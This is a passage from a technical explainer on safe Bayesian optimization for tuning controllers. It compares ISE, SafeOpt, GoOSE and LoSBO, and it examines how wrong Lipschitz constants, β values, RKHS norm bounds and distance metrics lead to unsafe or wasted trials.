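where p(z) is the probability of violation. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when z is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and approaches 0 as the answer becomes certain. In the table above, B has an entropy of 0.14 and A has one of about 0.000005. High entropy does not mean high danger. A setting with a 97 per cent chance of being unsafe has the same entropy as one with a 3 per cent chance, because in both cases the learner is fairly sure of the answer.

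A trial at x can reduce the entropy at z. The *mutual information* between them is the expected reduction,

I(x; z) = H(z) − the average of H(z) after a trial at x,

with each possible result of the trial weighted by its probability under the GP. ISE then looks for the best pair: x must be in the certified set, z can be anywhere, and the learner runs its next trial at the x that belongs to the pair with the highest mutual information.

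The exact average has no closed formula. Bottero and colleagues therefore replace the entropy with a bell-shaped curve, ln 2 · exp(−m²/(π ln 2)), where m is the estimated margin of z in standard deviations. The curve is a close match. For B it gives 0.138, and the exact entropy is 0.136. With this replacement, the mutual information depends on only two quantities. One is m, and the other is

q = ρ² · σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + s²),

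where ρ is the remaining correlation between g(x) and g(z), and s² is the noise variance at x. This q is the squared correlation between the noisy result at x and the true value at z. The information increases with q and decreases as z moves away from the threshold in either direction.

In the single-trial example, with a noise variance of 0.01, the farther setting has a 13 per cent probability of violation and an entropy of 0.38. A trial at the nearer setting would reduce that entropy by 0.17 on average. Repeating the original trial would reduce it by about 0.0003, roughly 500 times less. The imagined-measurement rule also favours the nearer setting, but does not show how large the difference is.

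### Why ISE often picks the edge, and when it does not

ISE often picks settings on the edge of the certified set because the most uncertain settings lie outside it, where the learner may not run trials. With β = 2, a setting certified by its current lower bound has at most a 2.3 per cent probability of violation, so its entropy is at most 0.11. Settings with higher entropy are all outside the set. The certified settings most correlated with them are usually the nearest ones, which lie on the edge.

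Other factors can outweigh nearness. A trial close to an earlier one adds little information because σ(x) is already small there. Once the learner has located the edge accurately, a trial inside the set may be more informative. ISE can select such a trial because z can be any setting, including x itself.

Uneven noise can also shift the choice inwards. Suppose two certified settings both have a variance of 0.25 under the GP. One is on the edge and has a correlation of 0.9 with an undecided setting outside, but measurements at the edge setting have a noise variance of 0.5. The other is farther inside and has a correlation of 0.6 with the same undecided setting, but its noise variance is 0.05. The values of q are 0.27 for the edge setting and 0.30 for the inner one, so ISE selects the inner one. SafeOpt would rate the two as equally good expanders, because their intervals are equally wide and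 its selection rule does not use the noise in the next measurement.

### ISE against SafeOpt and StageOpt

Bottero and colleagues first tested ISE on 100 functions drawn from a GP over two parameters, with 100 trials on each. They compared it with the first stage of StageOpt, which expands the certified set before optimization starts, and with the drone team's imagined-measurement rule. All the methods used the GP with β = 2 to certify settings, so they differed only in how they chose trials. This value of β limits the risk of each trial, but not the risk over the whole run.

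StageOpt's performance varied considerably with the Lipschitz constant, and ISE certified at least as much of the range as StageOpt did with any of the constants tested. ISE's results were about the same as those of the imagined-measurement rule.

A second test used the function e^(−x) + 0.05 with a threshold of 0, which is safe everywhere but approaches the threshold as x increases. When L was too small, StageOpt counted almost every setting as an expander and ran trials at negative x, where the function is far above the threshold and trials were unlikely to enlarge the safe set. When L was too large, it ran out of expanders as soon as the estimates came close to the threshold. Overestimating L is cautious when L is used to certify settings as safe, but if L is used only to choose trials, an error in either direction wastes trials.

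The team also tuned simulated controllers. For an inverted pendulum with two gains, the safety limit applied to the highest angular speed in each trial, and ISE had certified essentially the full safe set after 50 trials. For a pole balanced on a cart, with three gains and a limit on the pole's angle, ISE and StageOpt both certified the full safe set in a similar number of trials. StageOpt's grid becomes very large beyond three parameters. ISE works on continuous ranges instead, and it kept expanding its certified set in a test with five parameters. However, each choice requires searching over x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions.

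In 2024, Bottero and colleagues extended ISE to optimization. Their method, ISE-BO, gives each certified setting two scores: how much a trial there would reveal about the safety of another setting, and how much it would reveal about the best safe value. It runs the trial with the highest score of either kind. In 50 runs on random functions of two parameters, ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well, whether reward and safety were the same function or independent. They also broke the safety limit at about the same rate, while an optimizer without a safety rule broke it hundreds of times as often. The two methods also performed similarly in 30 runs on a simulated rotary pendulum.

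ISE-BO did better on a function designed so that the route to the best safe setting passed through a stretch barely above the threshold. Crossing that stretch required very precise measurements, which ISE-BO made. SafeOpt took longer if L was set too high or too low. An optimizer that looked only for the best value within the certified set spent most of its trials around a local optimum, on the other side of the stretch from the best setting.

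ISE-BO also had a clear advantage over SafeOpt when the noise was uneven. In the 2024 tests, it found better settings in the same number of trials, averaged over 30 runs. The test functions had four and six parameters and two equally good optima, and the noise variance was ten times as high in one half of the range as in the other. The 2022 paper reported a similar result with nine and ten parameters over 70 runs, in which ISE also outperformed the imagined-measurement rule. In both cases, ISE used known noise levels, which the competing selection rules did not use. An engineer who did not know these levels would have to estimate them first.

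These results give a good reason to prefer ISE when noise is uneven or L is hard to choose. They show little difference between the methods when noise is even and L is suitable. All the comparisons were in simulation.

### How the guarantees differ

SafeOpt's theorem sets a target for exploration, the reachable set. Anyone who knew g, L, the starting settings and the measurement error ε could compute this set before the first trial. A method that certifies safety through the GP has no such simple target, because what it can certify from a given set of trials depends on how the GP generalizes from them.

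The 2022 theorem for ISE is therefore weaker. It guarantees that if the certified set stops growing, the GP's variance eventually falls below any chosen level everywhere in that set. ISE therefore cannot leave part of the set poorly measured forever when better data there might have allowed further growth. The theorem does not show how large the set will become.

For finite lists of settings, the 2024 paper also defines a reachable set, all of which ISE certifies with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition uses every GP that some sequence of trials could produce, as long as its confidence bounds contain the true g and are within ε of its mean throughout the current certified set. A setting is reachable in one step if all of these GPs would certify it, and repeating the step from the starting setting gives the reachable set. This set is much harder to compute than SafeOpt's because it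 depends on all the GPs that might arise, and it may be small because all those GPs must certify each setting added.

ISE's guaranteed limit on the number of trials is also far less useful than SafeOpt's. SafeOpt's limit grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², while the proof for ISE contains the factor exp(4β²/(π ln 2 · v)), where v is the variance that the trials must reach. With β = 2 and v = 0.1, this factor is about 10³². ISE needed at most a few hundred trials in practice, so the theorem is best read as a proof that the search does not get stuck. The full safety guarantee requires β to grow with the number of trials, and for that case Bottero and colleagues support the existence of a finite limit with a plotted example.

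### Exploring only where the task requires it

ISE gives equal weight to every setting whose safety is undecided, whether or not the engineer would want to use it. Two other methods direct exploration towards settings relevant to the task.

Bottero and colleagues describe parallel work by Hübotter and colleagues (2024) on an algorithm called ITL. The user names a target set, where the function's values matter, and a sample set, where trials are possible. ITL runs the trial that reveals most about the values in the target set. If the target set contains the settings that might be best and the sample set is the certified set, ITL becomes a safe optimizer. It gathers information about the function's values, while ISE's exploration score concerns only whether a value is above or below the threshold.

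*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposed GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration), which adds safety to an existing optimizer that has none. GoOSE keeps a certified set and an *optimistic set*, which contains every setting that the learner could still certify if g took the most favourable values within its bounds, less an allowance ε for measurement error.

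1. The optimizer suggests a setting from the optimistic set.
2. If the suggestion is in the certified set, the learner runs it and passes the result to the optimizer.
3. If it is not, GoOSE ranks the undecided settings by how useful they would be for reaching the suggestion. It takes the highest-ranked ones that a trial might certify, and tries the most uncertain certified setting that could certify one of them.
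4. GoOSE repeats step 3 until it has certified the suggestion or removed it from the optimistic set. In the second case, the optimizer makes a new suggestion.

Suppose in the running example the learner has certified [2, 6] and is searching for the highest value of g. An optimizer might suggest 7. GoOSE would then run trials near 6, which could extend the certified set towards 7. It would not try settings near 2, where the values are low, even though they are also on the edge of the certified set. SafeOpt can run trials at both ends. If every undecided setting has the same rank, GoOSE also explores the edge regardless of the task, as earlier methods did.

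The theory behind GoOSE uses a Lipschitz constant with the distance defined by the kernel, and guarantees that all trials are safe with high probability. Its upper bound on the number of safety measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, but GoOSE takes that many only if the optimizer's suggestions require it. In the experiments, Turchetta and colleagues instead used GP confidence bounds both to certify settings and to find expanders, because the Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate. They set β to 3, which caps the probability of violation at about 0.13 per cent for each trial.

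In tests on 40 random functions of one parameter and ten of two parameters, GoOSE approached the best safe value in fewer trials than SafeOpt or StageOpt did. The gap was wider with two parameters because a two-dimensional set has more boundary that is irrelevant to finding the optimum.

Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a rover looking for a safe path between two points on Mars, using elevation maps of 16 locations and 64 pairs of start and goal points. The rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees, a cautious limit for a vehicle that can climb 30. GoOSE found its first safe path with 30 per cent of the measurements needed by an earlier method that explores the whole boundary. A third method, SEO, needed 38 per cent. The cost of SEO's exploration route was only 0.7 per cent of the earlier method's, compared with 12.7 per cent for GoOSE. But SEO took about 14 times as much computing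 time per step as GoOSE, and it isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

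## What happens when the assumed constants are wrong?

A certified radius depends on L, and a GP's confidence bounds depend on β. An engineer has to supply both, often with no way to check them. In the running example, the smallest valid L is 3. The table shows what happens under the 0.5 rule if the engineer assumes 6 or 1 instead.

| Assumed L | Flagged as risky | False alarms | Risky settings missed |
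|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | all of [1, 8] except θ = 7 | [1.5, 7.5] except θ = 7 | none |
| 3 | [1, 4) and (7.5, 8] | [1.5, 4) | none |
| 1 | [1, 2) and (7.83, 8] | [1.5, 2) | (7.5, 7.83] |

With L = 6, a setting needs a margin of 3 to have a radius of 0.5, and only the peak has that much. The rule catches every setting near the unsafe set, but it also rejects almost the whole safe range. With L = 1, a margin of 0.5 is enough. The setting 7.6 has a margin of 1.2, so the rule gives it a radius of 1.2, although the unsafe set begins 0.4 away. L = 1 also raises false alarms between 1.5 and 2, because it is still twice the slope on the gentle side. A single constant can therefore underestimate the distance to the unsafe set in one part of the range and overestimate it in another.

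A learner that assumed L = 1 could soon run an unsafe trial. Suppose it starts from A and its measurements are exact. It certifies settings up to 4, then 5.5, then 7.75. It can now measure at 7, where the margin of 3 appears to certify everything up to 10, even though the safety value at 10 is −6.

### The cost of overestimating L

Too small an L leads to accidents, so the natural advice is to guess high. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, measured the drawbacks of overestimating L. Their L applies to a system's dynamics instead of a safety function over parameters. It limits how much the next state can differ between two state-action pairs, relative to the distance between the pairs.

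The learner begins with an uncertain model, which lists several possible next states for every pair. A *feasible zone* is a set of pairs from which the learner can go on meeting the constraints for ever, whichever of the listed states comes next. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It records the true next state for every pair inside that zone. Outside the zone, it deletes listed states that L rules out, given what it has recorded.

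Each deletion makes the model less uncertain, which can enlarge the zone in the next round. With a larger L, the algorithm can rule out fewer states.

| System | Assumed L | Rounds before exploration stopped | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
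| Double integrator | 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.55% |

The double integrator is a simulated point whose velocity changes with each action. Overestimating its constant by 10 per cent added two rounds, while overestimating it by 16 per cent stopped exploration almost at once. The change is abrupt because if the first deletions do not enlarge the zone, the learner gets no new data and can make no further deletions.

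For the pendulum, Yang and colleagues also used separate constants for the state and the action. Raising the state constant from 3 to 4 had no effect, but raising the action constant from 2 to 3 cut the share found from 52 to 10 per cent. An engineer with time to estimate only one constant accurately would therefore do better to choose the action constant.

These were noise-free simulations on coarse grids, so the point at which exploration collapses will differ elsewhere. SafeOpt on a grid can fail similarly, because it certifies no new settings when the radius is shorter than the grid spacing.

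Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. The last condition is hard to meet because the engineer can see when L is small enough for exploration to work, but not whether it is still large enough to be valid.

### Can data supply L?

Methods from global optimization and control can estimate a Lipschitz constant from measurements, but Fiedler and colleagues consider them unsuitable where every trial must be safe. Estimating the constant requires trials, and the learner needs the constant to know which trials are safe.

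In the running example, a learner that stays below 7 finds a slope of 0.5 between every pair of settings, however many trials it runs. A valid L would be at least six times that, but the learner can't tell this from its data. Exact measurements establish that L is at least the steepest slope observed, but they can't establish an upper limit. Noise can also make the estimate too high. If each measurement can be off by 0.1, two settings 0.01 apart can appear to have a slope of 20 between them even where g is flat.

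Yang and colleagues suggest using data collected earlier. The engineer repeatedly draws a batch of pairs from the data and records the steepest slope in each batch, then estimates L by fitting a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. This avoids new trials, but it works only if the old data cover the steep parts of the function. Records from normal operation below 7 would give a steepest slope of 0.5 in every batch.

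The other answer is to get L from outside the trials. In their 2025 summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or high-fidelity simulation, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Because a simulated crash does no damage, an engineer can use a simulator to examine the steep regions that a real learner must avoid. In their 2024 paper, they also mention sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly a system's outputs respond to its inputs.

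A braking vehicle shows how physics can supply a bound. Let θ be the vehicle's speed, which is at most 10 metres per second, and suppose an obstacle is 10 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second, it stops after θ²/10 metres. The clearance is then

g(θ) = 10 − θ²/10.

The slope has size θ/5, which never exceeds 2, so L = 2 is valid. At 6 metres per second, the margin is 6.4 metres and the certified radius is 3.2 metres per second, compared with a true distance of 4 metres per second.

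If the road is wet and the brakes are half as strong, the clearance at the same speed drops to 2.8 metres. An engineer who measures this clearance correctly but keeps L = 2 will calculate a radius of 1.4, which suggests that speeds up to 7.4 are safe, but the vehicle would hit the obstacle at any speed above 7.07. Physical knowledge removes the circularity, but the bound it gives holds only under the conditions assumed in deriving it.

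Researchers dispute how often engineers can obtain such a bound. Stenger and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that bounding a Lipschitz constant is not trivial either. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, agree that the constant is easier to interpret than an RKHS norm, but say that it too is typically unknown.

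### Slope bounds that hold only nearby

An engineer may know more about slopes around one setting than over the whole range. Suppose that a constant Lᵣ is valid within a distance r of θ. Then no unsafe parameter lies closer to θ than

min(r, margin/Lᵣ).

The limit r is needed because the constant says nothing about settings farther away.

As shown earlier, a constant of 0.5 is valid within a distance of 2 from setting A and gives the true distance. Within a distance of 1 from setting B, the steepest slope is 3, which equals the global constant, so B's radius stays at its correct value of 1. Local constants therefore rank A ahead of B, as true distance does.

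Local slope bounds do not always recover the full distance. The setting 4.5 is 3.5 from the unsafe set, but a ball of radius 3.5 around it extends past the peak onto the steep side, where the constant is 3. The best choice is r = 2.5, which stops at the peak and certifies a distance of 2.5. This loss does not affect the 0.5 rule, which flags the same settings as true distance, [1, 1.5) and (7.5, 8], when the slope bound is correct for every ball of radius 0.5.

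A local constant is dangerous when applied beyond the region where it is valid. Suppose a learner has run trials only between 6 and 7 and uses the slope there, 0.5, as the local constant for B. It will calculate a radius of 3/0.5 = 6, although the unsafe set is only 1 away.

### Log-barrier steps

*Log-barrier methods* use margins and slopes to limit one step at a time, without keeping a set of certified settings. From its current setting, the learner moves in a direction that increases

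f(θ) + η ln(g(θ) − h),

where f is the reward and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches 0. Its gradient is the gradient of g divided by the margin, so the push away from the threshold gets stronger as the margin shrinks.

A long step could still cross the edge despite that push, so the learner also limits each step to margin/(2L), which uses up at most half the margin if L is valid. If the learner starts from B and heads for the steep side with L = 3, its longest permitted steps are 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and it never reaches 8. With L = 1, the first step could be 1.5 long and end at 8.5, where the safety value is −1.5.

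A smoother function allows longer steps. If the slope of g changes at a rate of at most M, a step of length s can reduce the margin by no more than

|slope at θ| · s + Ms²/2.

In the dry braking case, M is 0.2 and the slope at 6 metres per second is −1.2. The learner could raise the speed by about 2.2 metres per second and still keep half its margin, compared with 1.6 under the global bound L = 2. But to do this, it has to know M and estimate the current slope from nearby trials. Log-barrier methods need no grid, which helps when there are many parameters, but they may settle at a local optimum.

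### When β is a rule of thumb

Methods that certify settings with a GP have the same problem with β. The safety theorems require very large values, but engineers usually use a small fixed number instead. Fiedler and colleagues list published work that used 2, 3 or 4. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants relied on some rule of thumb for β.

The theorem's guarantee no longer applies if β is fixed. A fixed β might still be large enough in practice, but the engineer can't find out by trial and error when no unsafe trial is acceptable, because a β that is too small could allow one.

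To see how often β = 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they produced 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements taken between 0 and 1. They fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the GP's mean over the whole interval.

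On average, the function left the bounds somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average, so the failure rate varied widely from one function to another. The test is demanding because three quarters of the range contained no measurements. It also counts any failure of the bounds, even at a setting the learner would never try.

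In a second test, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function with β = 2, and 2,862 runs included at least one unsafe trial. They gave SafeOpt a valid L, the function's steepest slope plus 10 per cent, but a valid L does not prevent unsafe trials if the lower bound it is applied to is too high.

### A computed β

Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt with a β that keeps the guarantee. They call this version Real-β-SafeOpt. In the notation used here, its formula is

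β = B + (R/s) √(2 ln(det(I + K/s²)/δ)).

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formulas, with B the bound on the RKHS norm. A computer can evaluate the determinant directly, so the engineer no longer has to work out γ, the most information the trials could have given.

In the GP example with a single trial, the second term is about 4.3 if the noise variance is 0.01, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Setting B = 10 then gives a β of about 14.3. At the untried setting with a correlation of 0.9, the lower bound falls from 0.89, its value when β was 2, to about −4.6. The learner can now certify only settings whose correlation with the tried one is above about 0.995.

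Using the formula for β shifts the risk of a wrong choice from β to the norm bound B and the kernel. When B was set to the true norm of 10, Real-β-SafeOpt ran no unsafe trial in 10,000 runs on the function that had caused 2,862 failures, but 1,338 runs included one when B was set to 2.5. Violations also occurred in another test, where the kernel's length-scale was four times too long.

### Why the RKHS norm is hard to bound

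Mathematicians can express an RKHS norm in several ways, and Fiedler and colleagues examined whether any of them could be used to get a numerical value for the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

Some methods calculate the norm from function values at a finite number of settings. As with L, this generally gives only a lower limit, such as the 4.5 in the earlier two-value example, because the function could vary more sharply at other settings. These methods also require exact values, whereas a learner has only noisy ones.

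For many common kernels, the norm can also be written as an integral over the function's frequencies that gives high frequencies much more weight. Even so, an engineer who knows a robot well has no way to work out whether the function's norm is 5 or 50. Fiedler and colleagues found no realistic case where anyone had derived a bound on the norm from practical knowledge. They suggest that the problem received little attention because most kernel methods only need the norm to be finite and never use its value.

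Choosing a very large B as a precaution can stop exploration altogether, and nobody can judge which values are large without a rough sense of the norm's size.

### LoSBO: safety from L alone

Fiedler and colleagues therefore removed the GP from the safety rule. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), assumes a valid L and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. After a trial at θ returns the value y, it certifies every θ′ for which

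y − E − L · d(θ, θ′) ≥ h.

The true value g(θ) is at least y − E, so this is the certified radius with a worst-case allowance for noise. If both constants are valid, no trial is unsafe, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability.

LoSBO still uses a GP to decide which certified setting to try next. A poor kernel or a small β can now waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one, so the engineer can adjust both freely, even during a run. The proof also works if the constant slope is replaced by any known limit on how far g can fall over a given distance, provided that the limit starts at 0 and increases continuously with distance.

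If the noise can reach ±0.1 and E = 0.1, a setting with a true value of 0.02 may be correctly certified and then return a measurement of −0.08. That looks like a violation to an operator and might trigger an emergency stop. Setting E to 0.2 prevents such false alarms, because every certified setting then has a true value at least 0.1 above the threshold.

LoSBO has no exploration guarantee. SafeOpt's proof does not apply to it because that proof relies on using the GP in certification. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO would fail to explore some unusual functions, although they encountered none in their experiments.

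### The head-to-head results

The main comparison used 100 random functions of one parameter, each with a norm of 10, and 10,000 runs per function. Each run lasted 20 trials. The last column measures how far the function's value at the algorithm's estimated best setting had risen from the threshold towards the true maximum.

| Algorithm | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Progress towards the maximum |
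|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β, B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The worst of the 100 functions under β = 2 had 2,862 failures, about seven times the average. Overestimating the norm by a factor of two kept every run safe, but more than two thirds of the runs never began to explore.

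LoSBO was safe and also found the best settings. Part of its advantage comes from using β = 2 to choose trials, which lets it explore more boldly than Real-β-SafeOpt can. The set-up also favoured LoSBO. Each starting setting had a value at least E above the threshold, enough to cover LoSBO's allowance for noise, and L was always correct because the experimenters calculated it from the function itself. The table shows that LoSBO performs better when all the constants are right, and that a wrong norm is dangerous. It does not compare a wrong norm with a wrong L, and the running example with L = 1 suggests that a wrong L can be just as harmful.

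LoSBO works on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, searches directly inside the balls that LoSBO's rule certifies. With one parameter, it performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it with up to ten parameters, but in those experiments they compared it only with random search.

The case against fixed β values is strongest when one unsafe trial could injure a patient or destroy a machine. For a robot that can fall over without damage, a method that fails in 4 per cent of runs may be good enough. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt and its variants have been applied successfully, but conclude that in practice these algorithms provide caution instead of hard safety.

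### Estimating the norm, sampling the noise, sampling the function

Later work has tried to keep GP-style bounds while requiring the engineer to know less. PACSBO and other recent methods estimate an upper bound on the RKHS norm from data. Tokmak and colleagues point out that such estimates are either heuristic or guaranteed only on average over a population of functions. A guarantee that holds for 99 per cent of functions could fail every time on the remaining 1 per cent, and the engineer does not know which group the robot's function belongs to. This matters because failures can be uneven across functions, as they were under β = 2.

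*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* addresses the noise instead. The method draws many random errors from a noise model and uses the largest as a bound. With a single safety function, the number of draws m must satisfy

(1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ κ,

where ν is the acceptable chance that a new error exceeds the bound, and κ is the chance that the draws were too lucky to give such a bound. The method makes κ smaller with each trial. With the settings used in the experiments, ν = 0.1 and an overall κ of 0.001, it needs 71 draws at the first trial and 114 at the tenth.

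The bounds remain valid when some settings produce noisier measurements than others or when large errors are fairly common. In one such simulation, a standard method ran unsafe trials and the new method did not. However, the standard method was set up for errors of about 0.00001, thousands of times smaller than the actual errors over most of the range, so the result mainly shows the danger of a wrong noise constant. The new method also tuned two controller parameters on a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation. It still needs the RKHS norm, which was set to 1 in the experiments.

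Tokmak and colleagues (2026) use neither the norm nor L. They assume that the engineer can generate random functions from the same distribution as the unknown one. Their method adjusts each random function to fit the measurements, then uses the lowest and highest values at each setting as the confidence bounds. If the unknown function does come from that distribution, it is likely to lie between these bounds.

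In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard formula required 21,338 random functions, although only 41 of them touched the bounds. A refined formula needs fewer because it uses the number of drawn functions that touch the bounds. Its final bounds used 674 functions, and the whole procedure drew 1,877. The method can also handle functions with sudden jumps, for which no finite L exists on a continuous range.

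On a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor-driven arm swings horizontally to balance a rod, the method tuned two gains in 20 trials, none of them unsafe. The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result suggests, because it allows up to a 10 per cent chance at each trial that the bounds will fail. The engineer also had to choose the distribution from which functions are sampled, here bumps with a length-scale of 0.01 and random heights. That choice determines how steep the sampled functions are likely to be, and if the real function is steeper, the bounds may not contain it. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

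## Which distance between parameters should be used?

The certified radius depends on the metric d. When there are several parameters, the engineer must decide how large a change in one parameter counts as equal to a given change in another.

The true distance from θ to the unsafe set also depends on d, because it is the smallest value of d(θ, θ′) over all θ′ in that set or on its boundary.

Suppose a controller has a gain of 5 and a filter with a time constant of 1.0 second, which sets how quickly the filter responds. Trials are unsafe if the gain is above 7 or the time constant is below 0.5 seconds. In straight-line distance, the gain limit is 2 away and the time-constant limit is 0.5 away, so the time constant appears more urgent. If the time constant is measured in milliseconds instead, its limit is 500 away and the gain limit is still 2 away, so the gain appears more urgent even though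 the equipment is the same.

Units also affect which parameters a learner can certify as safe. Suppose the margin is 2, and the safety value can change by up to 1 per unit of gain and by up to 4 per second of time constant. If the time constant is measured in seconds, the certified radius is 2/√(1² + 4²), or about 0.49, so the time constant can move by up to 0.49 seconds, close to its limit of 0.5 seconds. If it is measured in milliseconds, the radius is about 2, so it can move by only 2 milliseconds. Both certificates are valid, but the second barely lets the learner explore the time constant.

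### Putting parameters on one scale

The table shows the distance to each limit under several metrics.

| Metric | Gain limit | Time-constant limit | Nearer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values, in seconds | 2 | 0.5 | time constant |
| Raw values, in milliseconds | 2 | 500 | gain |
| Share of range (gain 0 to 10, time 0 to 2 s) | 0.2 | 0.25 | gain |
| Share of range (gain 0 to 10, time 0 to 5 s) | 0.2 | 0.1 | time constant |
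| Difference in logarithms | 0.34 | 0.69 | gain |
| Multiples of expected drift (0.5 and 0.05 s) | 4 | 10 | gain |
| GP length-scales (1 and 0.5 s) | 2 | 1 | time constant |

The most common fix is to divide each parameter by its range. This removes the units, but the distance then depends on how wide a range the engineer chose to search. Extending the time constant's range from 2 to 5 seconds changes which of the two limits is closer, even though the added settings are far from both.

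Measuring distance between the logarithms of parameters doesn't require a range for each parameter. The distance depends on the ratio between the old and new values, so a gain that rises from 5 to 7 has moved less than a time constant that halves. Logarithms suit positive parameters whose plausible values cover several orders of magnitude, but they don't work for the drone's gains, which could be negative.

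A *weighted norm* lets the engineer set the exchange rate directly:

d(θ, θ′) = √(w₁(θ₁ − θ′₁)² + w₂(θ₂ − θ′₂)² + …).

Dividing by the range is the same as setting each weight to 1/range². If the engineer is worried that settings will drift after tuning, a better weight is 1/drift², where the drift is the change expected in service. The distance is then the number of expected drifts between the setting and the unsafe region. In the example, the gain is 4 drifts from its limit and the time constant is 10 drifts from its limit, so the gain deserves more attention.

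### Length-scales as a metric

A GP kernel already contains a metric. A common bell-shaped kernel with a separate length-scale ℓᵢ for each parameter is

k(θ, θ′) = exp(−r²/2), where r² = ((θ₁ − θ′₁)/ℓ₁)² + ((θ₂ − θ′₂)/ℓ₂)² + …

r is a weighted distance, measured in length-scales. The correlation between two safety values is 0.61 at r = 1, 0.14 at r = 2, and 0.01 at r = 3. A length-scale is roughly how far a parameter can move before the outcome at the old setting is little help in predicting the outcome at the new one. Converting both a parameter and its length-scale from seconds to milliseconds does not change r.

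Berkenkamp and colleagues set the drone's length-scales by hand. With 0.05 for each gain, the unstable setting (0.1, 0.1) lies about 14 length-scales from the starting gains, so the first trial gave practically no information about it. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes a later quadcopter study that used a length-scale of 0.1 for both the objective and the safety constraint, and set each derivative gain to 2√(proportional gain). Distance along this curve does not account for unsafe settings off it. This is harmless while the learner follows the rule, but the distance gives no protection if one gain later drifts independently.

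A program can instead learn the metric by fitting the length-scales to the measurements. This has the same weakness as estimating a Lipschitz constant, because if all the trials are in a region where the measurements change slowly, large changes to the parameter can look safe when they aren't.

The form of the kernel matters as well as its length-scales. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tuned an electric motor with three controllers and six gains of different ranges. They gave each gain its own length-scale and built the kernel from sums of one-gain kernels and their products. In the simplest such kernel, a plain average of six one-gain kernels, two settings that agree in five gains have a correlation of at least 5/6, however much they differ in the sixth. With the bell-shaped kernel above, the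 correlation would be near 0 if the sixth gain differed greatly. The additive kernel extracts more information from each trial, but it treats settings as similar even when one gain has changed enough to cause a failure on its own.

Wang and colleagues also used plain straight-line distance to define which tested setting is nearest to each point on the edge of the certified set. That definition depends on the units of the gains, but their algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, is unaffected because it never computes this distance. While expanding the certified set, it tries the setting on the edge with the highest uncertainty under the GP.

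### What the kernel distance can and cannot replace

The RKHS norm is a valid Lipschitz constant under the kernel distance √(2 − 2k(θ, θ′)). *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) proves this for the general form of this distance, √(k(θ, θ) − 2k(θ, θ′) + k(θ′, θ′)).

For the bell-shaped kernel, settings 1, 2 and 3 length-scales apart have kernel distances of 0.89, 1.32 and 1.41. The kernel distance never exceeds 1.414, so it is informative about nearby settings but nearly useless for ranking distant ones, such as those 3 and 30 length-scales away.

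Fiedler also notes that the kernel metric generally does not depend on any metric the engineer already has, such as distance in volts or seconds. Converting between the two is sometimes easy. With a bell-shaped kernel, the kernel distance is never more than r, so for one parameter a norm bound B gives an ordinary Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ. If B = 10 and ℓ = 0.05, then L = 200.

With other kernels, the norm cannot be converted into a value for L. Fiedler shows that a kernel can satisfy a Lipschitz condition in the engineer's metric even when some functions built from it do not. The kernel exp(−distance/ℓ) is an example. When the separation shrinks a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001 length-scales, the kernel distance shrinks only tenfold, from 0.14 to 0.014. A function with a modest norm can therefore be arbitrarily steep over very short separations.

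### Nearest failure or nearest success

Besides a metric, the learner needs something to measure distance to. It doesn't know the unsafe set, but it may have records of failures, safe trials or both.

In the running example, suppose an old accident report records a failure at θ = 9, and the learner has run safe trials at θ = 2, 3 and 4.

| θ | Distance to known failure | Distance to nearest safe trial | True distance to the unsafe set |
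|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

A known failure belongs to the unsafe set, so the distance to it is never shorter than the true distance to the set. A small distance to a known failure therefore means the unsafe set is close, but a large one doesn't mean it is far away, because there may be a nearer, undiscovered failure. The certified radius can underestimate the true distance but never exceeds it if L is valid.

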